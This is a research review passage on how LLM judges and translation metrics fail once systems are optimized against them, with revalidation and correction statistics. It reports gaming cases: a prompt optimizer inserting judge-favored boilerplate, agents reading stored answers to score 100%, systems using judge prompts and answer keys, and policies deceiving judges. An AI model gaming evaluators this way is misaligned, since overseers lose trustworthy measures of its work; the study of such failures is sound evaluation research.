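UMBRELA, an open-source version of a tool from Microsoft's Bing, has a language model assign the grades instead. Its developers, Upadhyay and colleagues, ranked 75 entries from TREC 2024 by UMBRELA's grades and again by human grades. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

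τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.89, so the rankings ordered only 5.5% of pairs differently. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace human ones.

An automated judge that grades passages can also rank them. A developer can have the judge grade the first 100 passages a search engine finds and then sort them by grade, keeping the original order for ties. This resembles best-of-n, since the judge's score decides which passages the user sees first. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined what happens when the same judge then evaluates the new ranking.

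Clarke's team had entered two systems of this kind at TREC 2024. One reranked the organizers' baseline with a judge's grades, raising it from 9th to 4th place by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. The team designed the other to exploit automatic evaluation. It pooled the top passages from 15 search methods, had GPT-4o grade them using a prompt from an earlier paper, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. This system placed 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades.

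Few other entries contained a judge, so Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if they all did. They reranked every entry using UMBRELA's grades and compared the two rankings again:

| Systems compared (best by human grades) | τ for the original entries | τ after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
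| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

UMBRELA and people disagreed on the order of 8% of pairs among the top 60 before reranking and 18% after. Among the top 20, however, most of the disagreement existed before reranking. The negative figure for the top five is striking, but it is based on only ten pairs, seven of which UMBRELA and people put in opposite order.

Reranking with the judge generally improved the search engines, according to human grades, but it made the judge worse at comparing them. Twelve reranked systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades. The human scores are so close together that the order of those 12 systems could be largely chance, especially as people had graded only 27 of the 301 queries, so even a perfect judge might have trouble matching it. The inflation in UMBRELA's scores is harder to dismiss, although even a list in one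 person's ideal order would probably score below 1 by another person's grades.

### Dietz's argument

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this will happen across the whole field without anyone intending to cheat:

1. Researchers validate a judge on the systems available at the time, few of which contain a judge.
2. Developers build similar judges into new systems, to rerank passages, filter training data or supply training labels, because this really does improve the results.
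3. The new systems now share models, prompts or training signals with the judge that evaluates them. The original validation covered only systems that were independent of the judge, so it no longer applies.
4. Leaderboard scores partly reflect how well a system reproduces the judge's verdicts. A worse system can come out ahead, and companies and researchers may adopt it.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that the leaderboard still looks sound, so the problem goes unnoticed and more developers add judges to their systems. It illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. If the relevant passages were defined as the first 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score however good or bad it was.

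Dietz also expects judges to reach a ceiling. A judge can only distinguish systems by qualities it can detect, so once the best systems satisfy everything it checks, they all get about the same score. This could happen even if the systems and the judge share no model.

Clarke and Dietz's human grades support the second step, and their simulation supports the third. The fourth is a prediction, and Dietz gives no example of a field that adopted a worse system for this reason.

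Dietz is also pessimistic about safeguards such as panels of judges, varied prompts and hidden labels, because developers can build the same things into their systems. Dietz sees human judgment as different because nobody can embed it as a reusable component. This is a little too simple, because developers can build in human judgments that have already been made, though not future ones. The reward models in OpenAI's summarization study, for example, had learned from human choices, and policies still exploited those models.

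### Guessing the answer key

Hidden labels offer some protection, depending on how easily a system can guess them. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Knowledge* on systems that search documents and write a report with citations. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, checks whether each citation supports its sentence and whether the report covers a list of key facts, or "nuggets". For example, a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup should say what the lawsuits allege.

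The researchers used 19 report requests from TREC 2024. For each request, human assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets without help from a language model. The researchers built a report writer called Crucible, which generates its own nuggets and looks for sentences that address them. They then gave it two kinds of inside information.

Crucible used the judge's prompts to test its own sentences and dropped those that failed, which raised its citation score by 18% to 20%. Using the list of human-written nuggets raised the share of nuggets it covered by 44% to 59%. With both the prompts and the list, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four of the judge's measures.

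Near-perfect scores aren't surprising when a system has the answer key and the judge's prompts, and here the system and the judge also ran on the same Llama model. The experiment shows the most that guessing could achieve, but doesn't measure how close a system would come without that help. Crucible did guess some nuggets on its own, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. Guessing should be even easier when a language model drafts the official list and people only filter it, as in some current evaluations.

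It is unclear whether the reports got better. The researchers compared two reports on one topic and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one trusted the filtered report's citations more. Results from TREC 2025 are a bit more informative. In one task, where an automated judge checked the citations, filtering raised Crucible's score from 0.83 to 0.99, and different versions then all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Dietz's ceiling would produce this pattern, but the tasks differed, so the automated judge may not fully explain the difference.

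Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation materials secret through blinded platforms such as TREC Auto-Judge. They also think future systems should adopt the citation filter, because it seems to help readers.

### Choosing translations by metric

Machine translation has a longer record of the same problem. Its neural metrics, such as COMET, are models trained on human ratings to predict translation quality, and they closely resemble the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. Some also need a human reference translation, while others, called quality-estimation metrics, compare the translation only with the source text.

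The simplest way to use a metric inside a translation system is reranking, which is best-of-n with a quality-estimation metric as the judge.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes it possible to use a metric that needs a reference, even though no reference exists for a new text. It treats the other candidates as references and picks the candidate with the highest average score against them:

score of y = average of metric(source, y, y′) over the other candidates y′

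Suppose a system produces translations A, B and C, and the metric scores the similarity of A and B at 0.9, A and C at 0.7, and B and C at 0.5. The average scores are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C, so the system outputs A. This method assumes that a translation similar in meaning to most of the others is less likely to contain an unusual mistake. But similarity here is whatever the metric measures, so the metric's biases influence the choice.

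People generally prefer translations chosen this way to a model's default output, but the improvement is hard to measure. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found through human evaluation that when a system optimized directly for a neural metric, that metric usually agreed less with human judgments and could no longer rank systems reliably.

#### Spill-over to related metrics

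A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, show why this may not be enough. They had a 7-billion-parameter model produce 20 candidates for each text and used MBR to choose among them. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Selection | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
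|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default translation | 87.2 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

The first four are neural metrics, and the last two measure how much of the wording matches a reference translation. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.2 points, which would normally mean a better than 90% chance that people prefer the new system. The related metrics CometKiwi and xCOMET rose by 0.7 points, but the two wording metrics fell by about 4. A good paraphrase can also lose points on wording, so the fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse.

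For individual translations, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction about 63% of the time, and for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from a 2024 competition. Systems that used MBR with COMET tended to get higher COMET scores than their human scores would predict, based on the systems that didn't use it.

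Language-model judges had the same weakness. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell by 0.8 points.

Using a metric earlier in development did less damage. Pombal and colleagues also trained small translation models on data selected by different metrics. Each metric scored the model trained on its own selection highest, but nearly all the metrics, including those based on wording, scored these models above one trained on randomly chosen data. This fits the idea that agreement declines more as optimization pressure increases.

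One proposed correction predicts what the affected metric's score would have been without the bias. It uses the scores of several other metrics and how they relate to the affected metric's scores in unaffected systems. The correction ranked translations and systems more accurately than existing metrics for most language pairs. It needs no new human ratings, but it can't remove a bias that all the other metrics share.

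### The WMT competitions

The best evidence from human ratings comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organizers first rank systems with automatic metrics, then have people, mostly professional translators, rate the leading ones.

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Unbabel-Tower70B, which used MBR with COMET. The system came first for all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, which averaged CometKiwi and an unrelated metric. By human ratings, it was in the winning group for eight of them. On English to Spanish, it came fifth of 13 systems, with a human score of 88.9 out of 100 compared with 93.4 for the best system. The metrics overrated it, but it was still among the best systems in the competition.

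When the organizers released the next year's automatic results in August 2025, they warned that these too might favor systems that rerank by metric, and said that human ratings would replace them (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*).

One system that year, Shy-hunyuan-MT, went further than reranking. Its developers trained it with GRPO, using a reward based on xCOMET and GEMBA, a prompt for judging translations with a language model. The organizers' automatic ranking combined five metrics, including GEMBA with two different language models and a smaller version of xCOMET. This ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for every language pair but one.

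People were less impressed, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The automatic ranking put the system first for all of the pairs below:

| Language pair | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, best machine system | Its place among machine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2nd |
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 4th |
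| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2nd |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2nd |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5th |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 12th (tied) |

The organizers used neural metrics for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Across those 14, the system's median rank by average human score was fourth, and it ranked first only for English to Korean. Egyptian Arabic is a special case because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which a metric can easily fail to detect if the expected variety isn't specified. Another system with a good automatic ranking also got 3.2, so optimization may not have caused that failure, though these rewards evidently didn't prevent it.

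This is close to the ideal experiment, with reinforcement learning against a judge and a metric, evaluation by related scorers, and human ratings in many languages. But people did not rate the model before its reinforcement learning. The training may well have improved the model, since it was the best system in the category for small open models and won there for ten language pairs.

The automatic ranking also misplaced systems that were probably never tuned to translation metrics. On English to Russian, it ranked Claude 4 twelfth among the machine systems that people rated, while people ranked it fifth. Some of the disagreement about Shy-hunyuan-MT could therefore be ordinary metric error, but that doesn't easily explain why the metrics overrated the same system in nearly every language. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar shifts for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training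 or reranking.

The 2025 competition also supports Dietz's point about safeguards. The organizers included GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank by metric, but some teams then used GEMBA itself as a reward.

Metrics had also influenced which systems people rated. The organizers couldn't afford to have people evaluate them all, so a system that people would have liked could be left out if its metric scores were low. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system in 2026, and WMT's task page for that year excludes only obviously bad outliers. The plan seems to have gone ahead, since the 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), came out in October with the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

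### Prompt tuning in production

Companies seldom publish their failures, so evidence from them is harder to find. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is an exception. It describes several months of automated prompt tuning for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review, with a language model as the optimizer.

The clearest case of optimizing against a judge involved a compliance checker that had to explain its decisions. The judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and favored certain terms. The optimizer discovered this and told the checker to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the checker became no better at finding problems. (None of the test suites is the right size to give both percentages, so the two figures may come from different sets of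 cases.)

Other failures came from the software around the judge. In one, the pipeline was tuning the judge's instructions to match reference ratings, and a change deleted the entire rubric. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's real scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the pipeline selected the broken version. A person caught the problem during a review. In another failure, agents that could read stored answers scored 100% on a set of contracts, compared with 68.1% in a sealed environment.

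Wahi also tried four times to improve the code-review judge by rewriting its rubric, without success. Making the judge write its reasoning before the score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 23 of 54 code directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), but the original rubric had already achieved 25. A model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories, so this is weak evidence about agreement with people.

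Wahi contained the failures mostly through ordinary engineering. The agents ran without access to files, and no component could both propose a change and apply it. Simple programs checked every change, and their rejections overrode any approval by a language model. The test suites also included cases that no system could legitimately pass, so a perfect score signaled cheating. In about 50 rounds of tuning, these and similar checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

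The pipeline also held out some cases from the optimizer. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is only two more passes. Held-out cases also can't reveal a trick like the standard passage, because the same judge grades them and would reward the same terms. The compliance suites guarded against such tricks better by comparing the checker's decisions directly with those of human reviewers.

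## How to revalidate a judge as outputs change

Revalidating a judge takes new human labels, which are expensive, so much of the skill is in choosing which outputs to label. The steps below come from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested them together on a policy trained against the judge being revalidated.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the original outputs, human labels and verdicts, and record the judge's exact version and prompt | Only recommended |
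| 2. Sample current outputs, both at random and from the top scorers, for each source model separately | Partly tested: error rates do vary with source model and selection, but nobody has compared ways of sampling |
| 3. Have people grade old and new outputs together, without seeing the judge's verdicts | Only recommended |
| 4. Calculate error rates in both directions | Tested in simulations and on chatbot comparisons |
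| 5. Repeat after any major change or warning sign | A few warning signs tested, schedules only recommended |
| 6. If the judge fails, stop optimizing against it, repair it and test it on unused outputs | Retraining tested, the rest only recommended |

### Choosing the outputs

The outputs used for revalidation should come from the policy's current checkpoint and answer the kinds of prompts for which the developer relies on the judge. A random sample shows how the judge performs overall. A second sample, drawn from the outputs the judge scores highest, shows what further training or selection would reinforce.

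The two samples need different weights if a developer combines them. Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 outputs, and people grade 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails. They find 20 bad outputs among the passes and 60 among the fails. Pooling the samples without weights gives a false-positive rate of 20/80, or 25%. But each graded pass represents nine outputs, and each graded fail represents one. The judge has therefore passed about 180 bad outputs and failed about 60, so its false-positive rate is 180/240, or 75%.

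Each source model needs its own sample because a judge can do well on one model's outputs and barely better than chance on another's, as Fiedler found on biology questions. The number of labels needed grows quickly. If a developer divides 100 labels evenly among five models, an agreement rate of 85% for any one model is uncertain by about 16 points, so it may be better to check only the two models that matter most. An exposure audit, which counts how often known flaws earn a reward, can suggest kinds of output to add to the samples.

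### Grading them blind

The human graders shouldn't know the judge's verdicts or which checkpoint wrote an output. *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide on Chrome for Developers, suggests having a language model draft the labels and experts correct them. This is faster, but it conflicts with blind grading, and an expert may accept a draft label that is plausible but wrong. If the drafting model makes the same mistakes as the judge, the measured agreement will then be too high.

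The same batch should include some of the original validation outputs. If people now disagree with the judge more often on those outputs too, the likely cause is a change in the graders, their instructions or the judge, rather than in the policy. Rerunning the judge on those outputs helps distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the graders or their instructions, because an unchanged judge should give roughly the same verdicts as before.

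At least two people should grade part of the batch, since people may also disagree more about optimized outputs. The graders need enough time, because training can produce outputs that mislead hurried graders, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### How many labels it takes

If a judge agrees with people on a share a of n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n).

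With 100 labels, an agreement rate of 85% is therefore uncertain by about 7 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 labels.

Detecting a change in agreement takes more human labels than measuring agreement once, because both measurements are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 labels before the change and 200 after. With 100 before and 100 after, the chance is about 50%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes almost 700 labels each time. Many original validations are too small for this, but a developer who kept the old outputs can still have people grade more of them.

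The judge can be tested by deciding in advance how much agreement with humans the task requires, then checking whether the whole confidence interval for the measured agreement lies above that level. This is better than looking for a statistically significant fall in agreement, since failing to find one is no reason to trust the judge.

Error rates are harder to estimate precisely than agreement. If people find ten bad outputs in a sample of 100 and the judge accepted eight of them, its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Estimating the rate to within about 10 points can take 100 bad outputs, which means grading 1,000 random outputs if a tenth are bad. A developer who mainly wants to know what share of accepted outputs are bad can have people grade only those. If they find no bad outputs among 100 accepted ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

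### When to repeat it

Developers should revalidate a judge when it grades a new source model, task or language. They should also revalidate it after any change to its prompt, rubric or underlying model, even if the new model is supposed to be better. If the judge's scores decided which checkpoint to release, people should check that checkpoint's outputs too.

No fixed revalidation interval is safe during training. Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 26 steps, while the policies that deceived the reference judge in the Meta and Yale study took 700 to 1,000 steps to start doing so. Easily measured warning signs can help a developer decide when to collect human labels. Examples are a widening gap between two judges' scores, a sudden change in the length or format of answers, and a self-internalization gap that stalls while the judge's score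 rises. Each can miss a problem, so it makes sense to reserve some labels for checks when no warning sign has appeared.

### What to do when the judge fails

The first step is to stop training or selecting on the judge's score and go back to the last checkpoint that did well with human graders. Then someone has to read the cases where the judge and the human graders disagreed. If the judge misapplied a sound rubric, a new prompt or retraining on recent outputs may fix it. If it correctly applied a bad rubric, it will do the same damage after retraining. If the human graders were careless, the problem may not be the judge.

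A repaired judge needs testing on outputs that were not used in the repair, because the repair may work only on the outputs used to make it. The judge also needs testing again soon after training resumes. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a policy was exploiting, the policy started exploiting another almost as quickly as it had the first.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A developer who only wants to know a model's average quality may not need to repair the judge. Lee and colleagues use a 1978 correction from epidemiology, developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate).

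Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate gives

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The true pass rate is (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where the denominator is Youden's J. Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's outputs and has a sensitivity of 95%. If its specificity is 85%, the true pass rate is 0.75/0.80, or 94%. If its specificity is 20%, the same observed pass rate corresponds to a true pass rate of 0.10/0.15, or 67%.

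A specificity of 20% is realistic. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges and found that they recognized over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones.

The correction is also much less certain for a poor judge, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. With human labels for 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the 94% is uncertain by about 5 points and the 67% by about 26, no matter how many outputs the judge grades. Having people grade 200 random outputs from the second model would give a margin of less than 7 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the poor judge.

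Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

The method itself works as intended when its assumptions hold. In the paper's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average. (The researchers give an example in which about 200 labels bring the width below 10 points. The corrected rate in that example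 is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. By their formula, a judge with the same error rates that passed 70% of outputs would need about 540.)

Their paper also recommends a formula for dividing the labels between good and bad outputs, after a pilot with about ten of each. For the judge with 85% specificity, the formula assigns about five sixths of the labels to good outputs, because nearly all of that model's outputs are good. This split is sensible for estimating the average, but not for measuring how often the judge passes bad outputs.

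AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tests a related method that models each judge's bias. With five sets of human-labeled outputs, the method's largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2%. The largest error was twice as large for the best method of combining verdicts from the 14 judges, so a few human labels evidently helped more than additional verdicts.

### What the correction can't handle

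The correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, because sensitivity is measured only on good outputs and specificity only on bad ones. Suppose the judge with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity grades a model whose outputs are half good, and passes 55% of them. When the model improves to 80% good outputs, the judge passes 79%. Applying the original error rates gives (0.79 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80, or 80%, which is the true share.

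Now suppose that training leaves the share of good outputs at 50% but teaches the model to make mistakes that the judge overlooks, so that specificity falls to 20%. The judge then passes 87.5% of outputs. A developer who corrected that figure using the original error rates would estimate that 91% of outputs are good, which is even further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

Correcting a pass rate for the judge's original error rates sometimes gives an impossible accuracy, which is at least a warning that those rates may have changed. Before training, Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 26.5% of wrong ones. It later accepted 91% of the smaller policy's held-out answers. The corrected accuracy is 121%, while the policy's actual accuracy was 25%. Any pass rate above the judge's original sensitivity gives a corrected accuracy above 100% and should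 prompt new human grading, unless the excess could be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that style or length may change a judge's error rates and suggest estimating those rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This helps if optimization only makes long answers more common, but not if it also makes them more misleading.

The correction also can't fix a reward, because it adjusts an average without identifying which outputs the judge got wrong. Applying the formula to each verdict would only shift and rescale all the rewards in the same way, which makes no difference to standard GRPO.

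### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels in a different way:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labeled sample

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. People grade another 200 drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 181 of these, but people consider only 151 good, which is 15 percentage points lower. The estimated share of outputs that people would consider good is therefore 90 − 15 = 75%.

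This works however badly the judge errs, because the human labels measure its bias on the kind of output being evaluated. But the labeled outputs must be a random sample of that kind. Bias measured before a model improves may not hold afterward. In the earlier example, where the share of good outputs rose from 50% to 80%, the judge initially passed 55% of outputs, so its bias was +5 points. Subtracting 5 points from the later pass rate of 79% gives 74%, which is 6 points too low, even though the judge's error rates never changed. Lee and colleagues prefer their own method for this reason.

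If a developer has only old labels, the correction based on sensitivity and specificity is the better choice, provided that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. After optimization, the developer can't know whether they have without new labels. Once the developer has a random sample of new labels, prediction-powered inference is better because it doesn't assume that the error rates are unchanged.

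A refined version takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human average. With the best weight, it is never less precise than the human average alone. If optimization has made the judge's verdicts useless, the best weight on them is zero and the result is the plain human average.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Judges are supposed to save labels, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how much they can save. They consider verdicts that are either good or bad, and any method that uses judge verdicts and human labels to produce an unbiased estimate. Such a method can make each human label worth at most

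1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This holds however many verdicts the judge supplies, and the refined form of prediction-powered inference reaches the limit when there are enough of them.

A judge can agree with people often and still do little to reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge described at the beginning, which agreed with people on 90 of 100 outputs but missed eight of the ten bad ones, has a ρ of only 0.27. With its help, 100 human labels would be as informative as about 108 without it.

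The paper's main result is that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if its rate of agreement with people is no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good. If 90% of outputs are good and the judge agrees with people on 90%, it makes as many mistakes as there are bad outputs, so its verdicts are too noisy to help much in estimating how many outputs are bad.

A fixed judge therefore tends to save fewer human labels as a policy improves, even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge. With a judge that has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, 100 human labels are worth about 283 labels without the judge when half the outputs are good, but only about 159 when 95% are good.

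In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge usually reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less. The clear exceptions came when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts made the reduction somewhat larger.

If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, a generalized version of the theorem raises the limit to a factor of four. A judge could be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialized judge. But open-ended writing and advice, for which developers most want judges, may not be much easier to assess than to produce.

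Dorner and colleagues also show that an uncorrected judge can rank models backwards once they surpass it. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right and marks other models by its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The judge disagrees with A on 5 questions and with B on 15, so it gives A 95% and B 85%, although B is better. Real models' errors overlap less neatly. When Llama 3 70B's answers served as the answer key for the ten best models on MMLU, the ranking changed considerably but did not reverse completely.

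### Letting the judge abstain

Instead of correcting an average, a developer can use the judge only when it is likely to be right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, have a judge compare pairs of answers and abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Human labels determine the threshold:

1. People label a calibration set of about 400 to 500 pairs, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
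2. Starting with a very strict threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
3. It then relaxes the threshold step by step for as long as this upper limit stays within the developer's tolerance.

Suppose a developer wants at least 85% agreement and accepts a 10% chance that the calibration set yields a threshold that misses this target. If 200 pairs are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 22 of them, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 14.4%. This is below the 15% maximum, so the threshold is acceptable. With 24 disagreements, the limit would be about 15.5% and the threshold would be too loose.

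The guarantee is that, in at least 90% of cases, a threshold chosen this way gives the desired agreement on the pairs that the judge doesn't skip. It doesn't cover the skipped pairs, which in the full system go to a stronger judge with its own threshold. Pairs that no judge is confident about are left for people to judge.

The number of skipped pairs depends on how well confidence predicts agreement. Jung and colleagues found that judges were badly overconfident when asked to rate their confidence, so they instead prompted the judge several times, each time with different examples of human choices, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. This halved the calibration error for GPT-4 Turbo. The pairs that the judges skipped were also harder for people, who agreed with the majority choice on 82% of them, compared with 90% of the others.

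The proof assumes that calibration and test pairs come from the same population. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers divided Chatbot Arena data so that no model appeared in both sets, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits:

| Desired agreement | Average agreement on unseen models | Pairs judged | Splits that met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
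| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

At the 85% level, the judges handled 63.2% of pairs when calibration and test pairs came from the same models, so new models reduced coverage by about 8 points but did not reduce reliability. By comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 78% of pairs when it could not abstain.

However, these were ordinary chatbots, not policies trained on the judges' verdicts. The threshold depends on a link between confidence and agreement that optimization could break. In Wang's experiment, the reward increased with the probability that the judge assigned to "Yes", so training favored answers that made the judge more confident, including wrong ones. A confidence threshold would keep many of the wrong answers that the judge accepted with the most confidence.

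Recalibrating on a few hundred new human labels would restore the guarantee for the current checkpoint, but the guarantee would lapse again as training continued. If the judge had become confidently wrong, the method would find few or no acceptable thresholds, and the drop in coverage would reveal the problem.

Dorner and colleagues also warn that if a judge abstains on more of one model's good answers than another's, a comparison of the models' average scores on the remaining answers will be biased, even if every remaining verdict is correct.

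### Revalidation in practice

Current advice to developers covers the first validation better than later ones. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Under this guidance, developers should run a judge repeatedly on the same output to check that its scores are stable, measure its agreement with human experts while correcting for chance, and use several judges instead of one. Each judge can score a single criterion, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two models should grade the same output.

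The second recommendation would expose a judge that accepts nearly everything, but the first would not, since such a judge is perfectly stable. None of the three, as Lagonsin describes them, calls for new human labels when the graded outputs change. Instead, the guidance suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice when evaluations deteriorate, without immediate human review.

That is useful only as an alarm, because judges can agree and all be wrong, as they were about the deceptive outputs in the Meta and Yale study. Ding (2026) warns in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorized shortcut or a preference for options in certain positions.

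Google's advice for web developers is more concrete about labels. *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts grade 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write down their reasons, with a second expert auditing some of the work. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* then says to adjust the prompt until the judge consistently matches the experts, and to test the judge on new inputs. This is a reasonable way to build a judge, but with 40 labels, an agreement rate of 85% is uncertain by 11 points, and if a tenth of the samples are bad, the experts will see only about four of them.

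For search evaluation, Dietz and colleagues recommend TREC Auto-Judge, a blinded platform that keeps evaluation materials secret. Developers could still optimize against a similar judge, so organizers would need new human grades to check whether their own judge continued to agree with humans.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a November 2026 study, is the clearest recent example of a team rechecking its judge. The researchers asked 11 models to write code for predicting outcomes, such as whether a child would be reported to a welfare agency again, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the code and accompanying explanations. They first validated the judge on six models in August. When they added five newer models in September, they collected new responses and one author graded them by hand.

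The researchers also kept their samples separate. They selected the main sample of 105 responses, which covered every model, prompt and subject, before the judge's verdicts were available. They chose another 45 responses specifically because they were hard cases. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out and replaced Sonnet 5 in the study, they checked 21 more responses from the new model instead of assuming that the earlier check still applied.

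The table combines the original validation samples and compares them with the main sample from the newer models:

| What the judge assessed | Original models: agreement (kappa range) | Newer models: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code estimates the right quantity | 100% (1.00) | 99% (0.95) |
| Whether the explanation recognizes the problem | 93% (0.81–0.89) | 90% (0.53) |
| Whether the explanation describes the code accurately | 98% (0.84–1.00) | 97% (0.00) |
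| What the response claims to have estimated | 96% (0.82–1.00) | 88% (0.76) |

Agreement on the accuracy of explanations barely changed. But as mentioned earlier, the judge matched 102 of 105 labels (97%) and missed all three inaccurate explanations. Three cases are far too few to estimate the false-positive rate, which could be as low as 29%. Still, because the judge missed all three, the 97% agreement is no evidence that it can catch an inaccurate explanation by a newer model.

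The fall from 96% to 88% in the last row is harder to attribute to chance, which alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 times. The judge matched the author on this question for only 16 of 21 extra responses from Sonnet 5.5. None of these models had been trained on the judge's verdicts for this task, so the judge can lose some of its agreement with the author even when no model has been optimized against it.

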